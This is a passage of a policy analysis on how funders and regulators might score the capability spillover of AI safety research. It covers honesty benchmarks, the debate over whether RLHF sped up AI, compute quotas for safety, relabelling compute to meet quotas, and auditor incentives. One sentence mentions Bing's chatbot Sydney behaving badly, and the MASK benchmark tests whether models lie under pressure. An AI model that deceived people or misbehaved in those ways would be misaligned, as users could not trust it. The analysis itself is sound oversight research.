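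Newer tests are designed to measure safety properties separately from competence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this for honesty by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, whether or not those beliefs are true. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with factual accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. A funder who had dropped honesty research because TruthfulQA scores were rising would therefore have made a mistake.

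The same approach works for plans that AI models write for robots. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates the ability to produce a workable plan from the tendency to avoid danger. Across 18 open models, danger avoidance improved a sixth as fast with model size as planning ability did. Larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans were workable.

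Researchers also disagree about what counts as capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between general capability and a model's tendency to behave safely. It measures capability with the LMArena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a test of alignment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that scores like the first principal component partly reflect a model's size instead of its abilities. This matters more if future progress comes from better training than if it comes from larger models.

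A single safety score would have a similar problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety tests on 134 models and found that three separate abilities fitted the results much better than one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that sensibly keeps capability and risk apart but averages six risk tests into one index. A model could do well on that index despite a serious fault in one area.

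### Testing the same model before and after

A funder could get closer to a spillover score by following Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure a method's effect on both safety and capability. The research team would test the same model before and after applying its method. Any extra training can change the scores, so the team should also give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training. Suppose the results are as follows.

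| | Honesty test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 50 |
| After ordinary training | 61 | 53 |
| After training with the new method | 70 | 54 |

The capability score rose by 4 points, but ordinary training accounts for 3 of them. The method added 9 points to the honesty score and 1 to the capability score. The team should repeat the comparison on several models, because one model might respond unusually, and use tests it didn't rely on while developing the method. It should also report each capability test separately, because the average could stay the same despite a large gain in planning.

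The funder could first check that the safety test measures more than general ability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests altering a model's personality and seeing whether its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same. If so, the safety score probably depends on something other than general ability.

Funders would have to make such reporting a condition of the grant, because developers of leading models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An applicant has no results to show before doing the work, so the funder could pay for a small pilot and release the rest of the money after seeing both the safety and capability scores.

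Even a careful comparison measures a change in test points rather than expected harm, so the funder would still have to judge how much danger an extra point of capability creates, and for whom. A method that halves the cost of training might not change the safety or capability score, yet it would let a developer train a much larger model for the same money.

The comparison also misses spillover that occurs when other people reuse an idea later. Suppose a team finds a way to identify the training examples that make a model dishonest. Removing them improves honesty and leaves capability unchanged, so the measured spillover is zero. Two years later, a company uses the same technique to find the examples that best teach programming, and its next model is much more capable. The funder could discover this only by tracing who used the technique and for what, long after paying the grant.

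## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a spillover judged in hindsight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one technique whose spillover people have tried to trace after the event. It trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much of the early work, and companies later used the method to turn language models into products. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm.

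In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg, and a formula that is slightly wrong may reward behaviour that nobody wants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with comparisons. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on its predictions. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with this probability:

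e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance to 88 percent. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The two companies behind the paper presented it as safety work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* called it a step towards safe AI systems, and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, linked it to DeepMind's technical safety team. Press coverage did the same, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

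### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In the blog post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, writes that he tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results were too poor to pursue. He says a larger team finished a first language project in 2019, and some of its members then began preparing the method for commercial use.

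Their work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own. It trained GPT-3 first on the written answers and then by reinforcement learning, using a reward model based on the rankings. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning for this larger InstructGPT model used less than 2 percent of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

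The small model's gain over the large one was in usefulness, not general capability, and some of it came from the written answers rather than from RLHF. RLHF at first lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the type of training GPT-3 had originally received. They also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation.

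In late November 2022 OpenAI released another language model trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, and a few days later ChatGPT.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano defends the work mainly by arguing that others would soon have done it, that it sped up AI only slightly, and that later safety research needed it.

Christiano argues that RLHF became more important commercially as models improved, and that companies would have adopted it once it mattered to them. He thinks that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without his help. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* calls Schulman a poor example because he also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. The critic wanted examples of RLHF teams with no connection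 to Christiano's. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano has good reason to claim that someone would eventually have done it. The 2017 paper cites more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or preferences, and its main contribution was to make the idea work with large neural networks. It is less clear that someone would have done it soon. Another commenter points out that the argument discounts the benefits as well as the harm. Christiano answers that doing things sooner matters. This is true, but it applies equally to the harm, so the defence depends on what people did with the extra time.

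On the second ground, Christiano's self-described wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks that training a model on good examples of conversation, without reinforcement learning, would have made ChatGPT about as successful. In his view, people were impressed because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

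The critic replies that the obstacle to selling a model was making it usable. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. The critic raised the estimate by half after a Reuters report, quoted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

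Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved badly enough in early 2023 for the critic to call it economically unviable. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would have made it a useful test, but nobody in the discussion knew how it had been trained. Another participant noted that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests careless training. A more useful suggestion from the discussion was that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but prevent many more bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot probably cares more about the bad answers, so a method with a small effect on average quality could still lead to an earlier release.

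The two sides' estimates ended up fairly close. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total that the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic said 8 to 16 weeks, assuming that the new money was three to five times as likely to speed up advanced AI as the average dollar. These estimates differ by a factor of 16 at most, whereas those in the influenza dispute differed by a factor of about 40 million. Neither side had much data, though, and the critic arrived at the $10 billion figure before working out which assumptions would support it.

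The third reason is that more ambitious safety methods build on RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers train them on the judge's decisions. Christiano argues that few people would work on the flaws of learning from human judgement while they thought the basic method was too expensive to use. With a working version, researchers can also see which of the predicted failures occur.

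However, he concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models the size of GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate to produce interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF, as Hendrycks and Mazeika would later advise. This weakens the third ground more than anything the critic wrote, because an early start helps only if the extra time is used.

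Christiano also doubts that holding RLHF back would have helped much. He expects that people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more suddenly when they noticed what the models could do, which would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay. He was judging his own work, and he acknowledges in the comments that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of what they do and that outside oversight is reasonable.

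Later publications confirm that RLHF became important but don't settle the dispute. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest systems, and Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, still describe it as the standard way to align language models with human preferences. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Is RLHF good for AI safety?* gave a 40 percent chance that the site's users would vote yes at the end of 2025. This forecast of opinion on one website is little evidence of RLHF's effects. Nobody seems to have published a more careful estimate of the acceleration than the one in Christiano's comments.

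### Estimating an acceleration

Suppose, for example, that safety research makes a technique available 12 months early, and that the technique accounts for a tenth of the field's progress during those months. The field gains 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 months. If someone else would have developed the technique only one month later, the gain would be 0.1 months, or about three days. This is why the two sides argued so much about whether someone else would have done the work.

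The gain may not last. If the technique is a single step that others would have taken a year later, the gain disappears after that year. The full 1.2 months remain only if researchers used the early start to make further progress.

The estimate so far leaves out investment. Suppose that the technique also leads investors to spend more by making AI products more attractive, and that every 10 percent of extra spending speeds up progress by 5 percent.

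| Extra investment | Months gained from investment | Total with the direct gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5% for one year | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 20% for four months | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% for two years | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% for five years | 6 | 7.2 |

The total depends heavily on how long the extra investment lasts. Christiano thinks people would have noticed the progress in language models anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In that case, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by about four months, and the total is only 1.6. If the race between Google and Microsoft would not have started for years without ChatGPT, the investment effect is several times the direct one. Records of spending before and after ChatGPT don't show what investors would have done without it, so they can't be used to tell which case is right.

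A funder also has to be careful when adding up such estimates. A commenter gives the example of two founders who would never have started their company without each other. Each has a counterfactual share of 100 percent, so the shares sum to twice the company's total effect. Similarly, RLHF, better base models and a free chat page may all have been necessary for ChatGPT's success.

The harm from months of acceleration depends on when the time is lost. Christiano points out that few people were working to make AI less risky in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous. The direct speed-up looks fairly harmless because it shortened the early period. Induced investment is more worrying because, if it continues for years, it also shortens the later period, when by his argument each week matters most.

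### What a funder in 2017 could have known

The direction of the effect was visible from the start. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that removing the need for a precise reward formula could extend the reach of machine learning, and described their results as a step towards practical applications. The method was already cheap, as training a system on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage.

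The size of the effect was much harder to foresee. The published experiments involved games and simulated robots, and Christiano's attempt with a language model had disappointed him. A funder would have had to predict that language models would improve enormously, that RLHF would suit them, and that a chatbot would attract investors. The critic recalls warning about the commercial effects, but only in the two years before 2023, and admits some of these memories may be wrong.

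In March 2017, three months before the paper came out, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stated that most of OpenAI's work was then on advancing the state of the art in AI. The money was for general support, so there was no single project to score. According to the grant write-up quoted in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the case for the grant depended on a partnership that would give the foundation a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. A score for RLHF alone would therefore have covered only a small part of the decision.

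Most of the scores from the previous two sections would have missed the spillover or given little idea of its size. A before-and-after test of InstructGPT would have shown a small loss of capability on some standard benchmarks, so a funder looking only for capability gains would have rated it harmless. RLHF would probably have qualified under the National Science Foundation's 2023 rule, because its safety gain doesn't come from better scores on ordinary performance measures. A share of funding reserved for protective research might well have paid for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire would have done better, since it counts helpfulness among the general goals of capabilities research. But a technique that slightly improves a product would get the same tick on that item as one that creates a market.

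To catch this kind of spillover, assessors would have to ask three questions about commercial viability: what stops people from using or selling these systems now, would the project remove that obstacle, and would the resulting income pay for more capable systems? In 2017 an assessor could have answered yes to the second question but could not have put a number on the third. By early 2022 the evidence was much better. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF increased usefulness more than making the model a hundred times larger, at a small fraction of the cost. They presented this as an argument for investing in alignment, but it also showed how much more attractive the product had become. A funder that rescored projects before each stage could have noticed this months before ChatGPT was released.

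If a funder used such a question to rule out grants, it would wrongly reject many proposals. Any method that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, and Christiano warns that a safety field that avoided everything useful might do no engineering at all. When the answer is yes, it would be better for the funder to estimate the months gained than to refuse the grant.

### Publishing interpretability research

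Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study* recalls that H3, a paper on language models, helped start it. Some safety researchers thought that H3 advanced capabilities and that interpretability findings had contributed to it. The participant thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as models grow. But the discussion lists several exceptions, such as attention, which lets a model weigh the relevant parts of its input and is now standard in language models. An interpretability paper may therefore have only a small chance of affecting capabilities but a large effect if it does, and a score based on the typical paper would miss this.

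*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* asks whether such findings could increase capabilities faster than they improve safety. One commenter thinks they could, because improving a network is easier than understanding it and far more people are trying to improve networks. This commenter would share findings at invitation-only workshops. Another commenter sees no need for special caution about the field, but thinks researchers should hold back any result they strongly suspect of advancing capabilities, whatever field it comes from. The second rule would hold back less research, but it relies on researchers recognising the danger in their own results, and few people could have known in advance which ideas about network structure would last.

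Some researchers see these gains as the purpose of the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. A funder could pay for this work as safety research and get the capability gains that others in the debate wanted to keep private.

Restricting publication can limit spillover when the danger comes from outsiders reading a paper. It would have limited the spillover from RLHF much less, because OpenAI helped invent the technique and could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything.

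## Dividing a laboratory's computing power between safety and capability research

In a large AI company, training a stronger model, testing a safety method and answering customers' questions all use the same pool of computing power, or "compute", so a manager who gives more to one has less for the others. A rule about how a company divides its compute would also affect research it doesn't publish, unlike limits on publication. Several proposals would reserve a share of compute for safety research.

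### A share of what?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), the company pledged in July 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to receive the compute. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a May 2024 Fortune article reporting that the company had broken the promise.

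OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 to safety research. Because that amount was fixed, safety's share of the company's compute could have fallen even if OpenAI had kept the pledge. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 20 percent of the starting amount is 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's summary. The proposal covers money as well as compute, and ethical use is a broader aim than preventing catastrophe.

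The third proposal, which is much more drastic, comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that the US government could make leading companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent and rise once the rules seemed to work. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

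The table compares the last two proposals on the same scale, using Gan's assumed starting division. The second row applies the one-third target to compute and leaves the customers' share unchanged.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety as a share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting division | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| A third of research for safety | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 33% |
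| AI Futures Project minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

The safety shares in the last two rows are fairly close, but one proposal leaves capability research with seven times as much compute as the other.

### Gan's model

Gan asks whether customers or capability researchers should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", which starts when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. Total compute doubles every six months.

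At any moment, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share of compute cuts its speed to about 71 percent of what it would have been. Because compute keeps growing, halving the share delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

The risk in each month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety researchers have learned:

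monthly risk = (risk from the current level of capability + risk from the latest gain) × e^−*S*

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the risk in every later month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*, where *H* is the sum of the monthly risks. An *H* of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent, and halving *H* lowers the probability to 50 percent.

In the baseline, safety research starts with 5 percent of the laboratory's compute. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Tripling the share to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

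The regulator has a "service budget", a cap on the value of the services customers lose compared with the starting division. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Gan also makes the value of services proportional to the square root of their compute, so customers can lose 22 percent of their compute before they lose 11.5 percent of the value. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35 percent, safety gets almost 15 percent, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 58 percent.

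Better timing lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of value to customers. The best rule of this kind that Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and cuts that share to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to the endpoint. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects every later month, and because customers give up less while the models are still relatively weak.

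The fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from an assumed scenario in an unreviewed paper. Gan takes the 75 percent from a figure that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example", and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan therefore assumes from the start that safety research works well. If it is a quarter as productive and the constant safety share is nearly the same, the probability falls only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. The probability also falls only slightly, from 99.98 to 99.25 percent, if the danger at the endpoint continues after the takeoff instead of ending with it.

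The model is more useful for comparing where safety research could get its compute. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends. In the baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research, provided customers could use the freed compute immediately. The reverse is true when capability research uses more than 64 percent of the total. Gan cites Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, which implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. Some of that was for free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

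### A spillover of 0.2

Gan then considers safety research that also advances capability. In this variant, the compute that drives capability forward is

capability research + 0.2 × safety research

so every five units of safety research do the work of one unit of capability research. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, three of which include this spillover. A regulator has to choose one constant division of compute without knowing which version is true, and it must stay within the service budget in all of them. If customers can use all the freed compute, the choice is 50 percent for capability, 14.5 percent for safety and the rest for customers.

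The table compares the probability of catastrophe under this fixed rule with the probability under the best constant rule a regulator could choose if they knew which version was true.

| How safety research works | No extra safety research | Fixed rule | Best informed rule | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 0 |
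| Spillover of 0.2 | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 5.4 points |
| Spillover of 0.2, and learning grows with total compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 5.9 points |

The spillover itself does little harm here. It raises the risk under the fixed rule by 0.6 points, because the extra safety research speeds up capability research by only about 2 percent and ends the takeoff about six days earlier.

The 5.4 points have a different cause. When capability arrives sooner, customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of what they gave up. They then lose less under the fixed rule than the budget allows, and a regulator who had known about the spillover could have used the difference for more safety research.

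Learning about the other features helps much less. If safety research is half as productive, any given share does less good, but the same shares are feasible and nearly the same one is best. In Gan's calculation, finding out whether there is spillover cuts the largest loss from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive leaves it at 5.9.

This result is odd for anyone who worries about capabilities externalities, because the information is valuable when spillover lets a laboratory do safety research while giving up less capability progress. It follows because Gan counts earlier progress as a benefit to customers and, in most versions, assumes that the danger stops at the endpoint. Gan also tests only one size of spillover and applies it equally to all safety research, from interpretability to training methods.

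The same one-fifth ratio matters far more under the AI Futures Project's minimums. The group assumes that safety research with 25 percent of compute would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent of compute directly for capability research. Since only 5 percent goes to capability research directly, the spillover doubles the effective amount. By Gan's square-root rule, progress at any given moment would be 41 percent faster than without the spillover. When a policy limits capability research more tightly, a larger share of the remaining progress comes from work classified as safety, so it matters more who decides the classification.

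### Who decides what counts as safety research

Each company currently decides for itself how to divide its computing power between safety and capability research. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed reporting how companies allocate compute and gave Anthropic's own figures. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent in the part of the research that AI led. Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is a different quantity. Readers comparing these figures with a quota could easily use the wrong total.

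Gan notes that the 6 percent relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic, according to its filing, plans compute as a single pool instead of by individual job. Still, 6 percent of research compute is less than 5 percent of all compute unless research takes up more than five sixths of the total, so even the AI Futures Project's low starting minimum might require Anthropic to do a little more.

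Outsiders can't work out from a company's papers what share of its research goes to safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. A count of publications therefore leaves out much of the capability work and makes the safety share look too large.

Work that serves both safety and capability research is hard to count, even for an honest company. Suppose a training run takes 10 percent of all compute, and staff judge that 30 percent of its purpose is safety. The run adds nothing to the safety share if the company classifies each job by its main purpose, 3 percentage points if it splits the job, and 10 if it counts any job with some safety purpose as safety work. The choice of counting rule can therefore change the reported share by more than Anthropic's entire safety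 effort.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to serve both safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because the company knows far more about its own work. It proposes making companies publish the results and code from everything they count towards the safety minimum, with exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that counted capability research towards the minimum would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the work was public.

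This rule avoids the classification problem, but it has drawbacks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the results less relevant to real products. The rule also spreads any remaining spillover more widely. Auditors would have to make sure that any capability progress was published, so a discovery that might have helped one company would be available to all of them and to rival states. The group also suggests an alternative, in which auditors judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the capability insights in its best models. The minimum would then depend on the size of this spillover. This would require better judgement from the auditors but keep dangerous results private.

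Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies start by logging the chip time each job uses, along with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. Someone would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. That takes only one distinction, while checking a safety minimum also requires separating safety research from customer service and monitoring. Dean and Larsen think the basic logging method is too easy to cheat if companies are under pressure to slow down, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could confirm a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent, as in their example, but could not reliably check a 5 percent safety minimum.

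Even a correct share of compute measures only what goes into research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies also use tests of AI systems and staff surveys to track whether AI is automating safety research as quickly as capability research. They suspect safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. Suppose safety gets 20 percent of research compute, and automation triples capability researchers' output per unit of compute but raises safety researchers' output per unit by only half. Safety's share of total output would fall from 20 to 11 percent while its share of compute stayed the same.

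### Meeting a quota by relabelling

A company that reports using 5 percent of its compute for safety can also meet a 20 percent quota without changing any of its work.

| Job | Share of compute | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 40% | Capability | Capability |
| Teaching models to follow instructions | 10% | Capability | Safety |
| Testing models before release | 5% | Capability | Safety |
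| Screening customers' requests for misuse | 4% | Customers | Safety |
| Interpretability research | 5% | Safety | Safety |
| Answering customers | 36% | Customers | Customers |

The reported safety share rises from 5 to 24 percent, although every chip does the same work as before. An auditor who put the new figure into Gan's formula would wrongly expect safety researchers to learn 60 percent faster. This is a form of safetywashing, but the company could defend each label. OpenAI, for example, presented its training of InstructGPT as alignment research, and testing before release could count as safety work because it can reveal dangerous abilities.

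Requiring publication would prevent only part of this. The company would probably hesitate to count its instruction training if it had to publish the code, since competitors could copy it. It could publish much of its testing and screening at little commercial cost, so it might still report 14 percent. Another check is to apply the new labels to the previous year's jobs. If safety's share was already 24 percent under those labels, the company has not increased it. This check requires records detailed enough to relabel, which is a good reason to start logging jobs before any quota takes effect.

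### Embedded evaluators

To check any of this, outsiders would need access to the computing jobs themselves. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The company committed to embedding evaluators from several independent organisations, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. According to Anthropic's post on measurement, the evaluators will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and will monitor measures such as the compute allocation. Other developers could reproduce Anthropic's index of automation with their own data and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

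A review published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the review had begun well before the commitment and was separate from the embedded evaluators. He did not say who the evaluators would be or when they would start.

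METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, which is much more access than outsiders usually get. Even inside a company, there may be little evidence to go on. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its judgment that the company's model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

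The November review also showed the limits of access. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining the speedup would help other companies go faster. The second reason, a concern about spillover, conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to publish any capability progress from safety compute. If Anthropic is right, the public will have to trust evaluators who have seen details they can't disclose.

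Such trust would be easier to justify if the evaluators had a legal mandate or at least a fixed task. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September provides for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it doesn't specify how much compute companies must give to safety research. Auditors can therefore check a company's controls without asking how it divides its compute between safety and capability research.

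Evaluators could draw a random sample of the jobs that a company counts as safety research, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen because a few training runs can use most of the compute. Two evaluators would read each job's code and results without seeing its label, then classify it as safety, capability or mixed. If they rejected the safety label for 20 of 100 sampled jobs, about 13 to 29 percent of the reported safety compute would probably be mislabelled. They could publish that estimate and how often they disagreed without revealing what any of the jobs did.

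## How incentives distort the scores

The people who know most about a project's spillover risk often stand to lose money or reputation if the score is high. The table compares who did the scoring in the eight cases and what pressure they were under.

| Case | Who scores | What they gain or lose | Who checks | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced-pathogen estimates | Critics, a researcher in the field, a hired consultancy | Critics wanted a pause, the researcher wanted to continue, the consultancy earned a fee | Each other, in journals and public comments | Nothing directly, though the estimates fed into policy |
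| US rules for high-risk biology | The investigator, then the institution and the agency | A grant, or a penalty for a wrong answer | A national review body, partly by random audit | Whether federal money may pay for the work |
| Mirror life | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells | They gave up a research goal | Academies and advisory bodies | Whether a funder refuses the whole line of work |
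| Stanford's ethics review | Applicants, then a faculty panel | Applicants want the money, panelists judge colleagues | The institute that pays | When the money arrives |
| Expert ratings of AI safety research | Researchers in the field | The standing of their own work | Readers | Nothing binding |
| Safety benchmarks | Developers and academics | A reputation for safety | Other researchers | Often what counts as safety progress |
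| RLHF in hindsight | One of its developers and an online critic | The developer's own record | Other commenters | Nothing, since the work was long finished |
| Division of compute | The company | Freedom to count capability work as safety | Outside evaluators, so far with limited access | Whether the company meets a quota, if there is one |

The scores that most directly affect who gets funding tend to start with someone who wants the money. Mirror life is the encouraging exception, because the scorers argued against their own plans and funders listened.

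### When an applicant does better to tell the truth

Suppose a researcher knows that a project is dangerous and must decide whether to declare the risk on the application. The grant is worth *G* to the researcher. The funder approves the project with probability *a* if the researcher declares the risk, and always approves it otherwise. An auditor detects a hidden risk with probability *q*, and the researcher then pays a penalty *F*, which includes any money the funder takes back.

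Declaring the risk brings the researcher *aG* on average, and hiding it brings *G* − *qF*. Honesty pays when *aG* is at least as large as *G* − *qF*, which means

*qF* ≥ (1 − *a*)*G*

The left side is the expected cost of hiding the risk, and the right side is the expected cost of declaring it. If the grant is worth $1 million, *a* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.02, declaring costs $700,000 on average, so the penalty must reach $35 million. Few laboratories could pay that. A penalty of $2.5 million is more realistic, since a laboratory with $500,000 a year in federal grants would lose that much if excluded for five years. At that penalty, the auditor would have to detect 28 percent of hidden risks. The US review body may audit at most a quarter of negative answers, so its audits alone would fall slightly short even if they were always accurate.

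The chance of approval matters as much as the penalty.

| Chance of approval after declaring | Penalty needed if detection is 2% | Detection needed if the penalty is $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | $50 million | 40% |
| 30% | $35 million | 28% |
| 90% | $5 million | 4% |

A ban gives applicants the strongest reason to hide a risk, because declaring it means certain refusal. A funder can weaken that reason without paying for dangerous work if it helps applicants redesign their projects when they declare a risk. Stanford's panel came close to doing this, and it eventually supported every proposal in its first year.

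Many researchers would tell the truth whatever the payoff, but the funder penalises them for it. Suppose ten applicants have dangerous projects, and five always declare the danger while five always hide it. With *a* at 0.3 and little detection, the five who declare get 1.5 grants on average and the five who hide get about five. About three quarters of the funded dangerous projects would then belong to people who lied about them.

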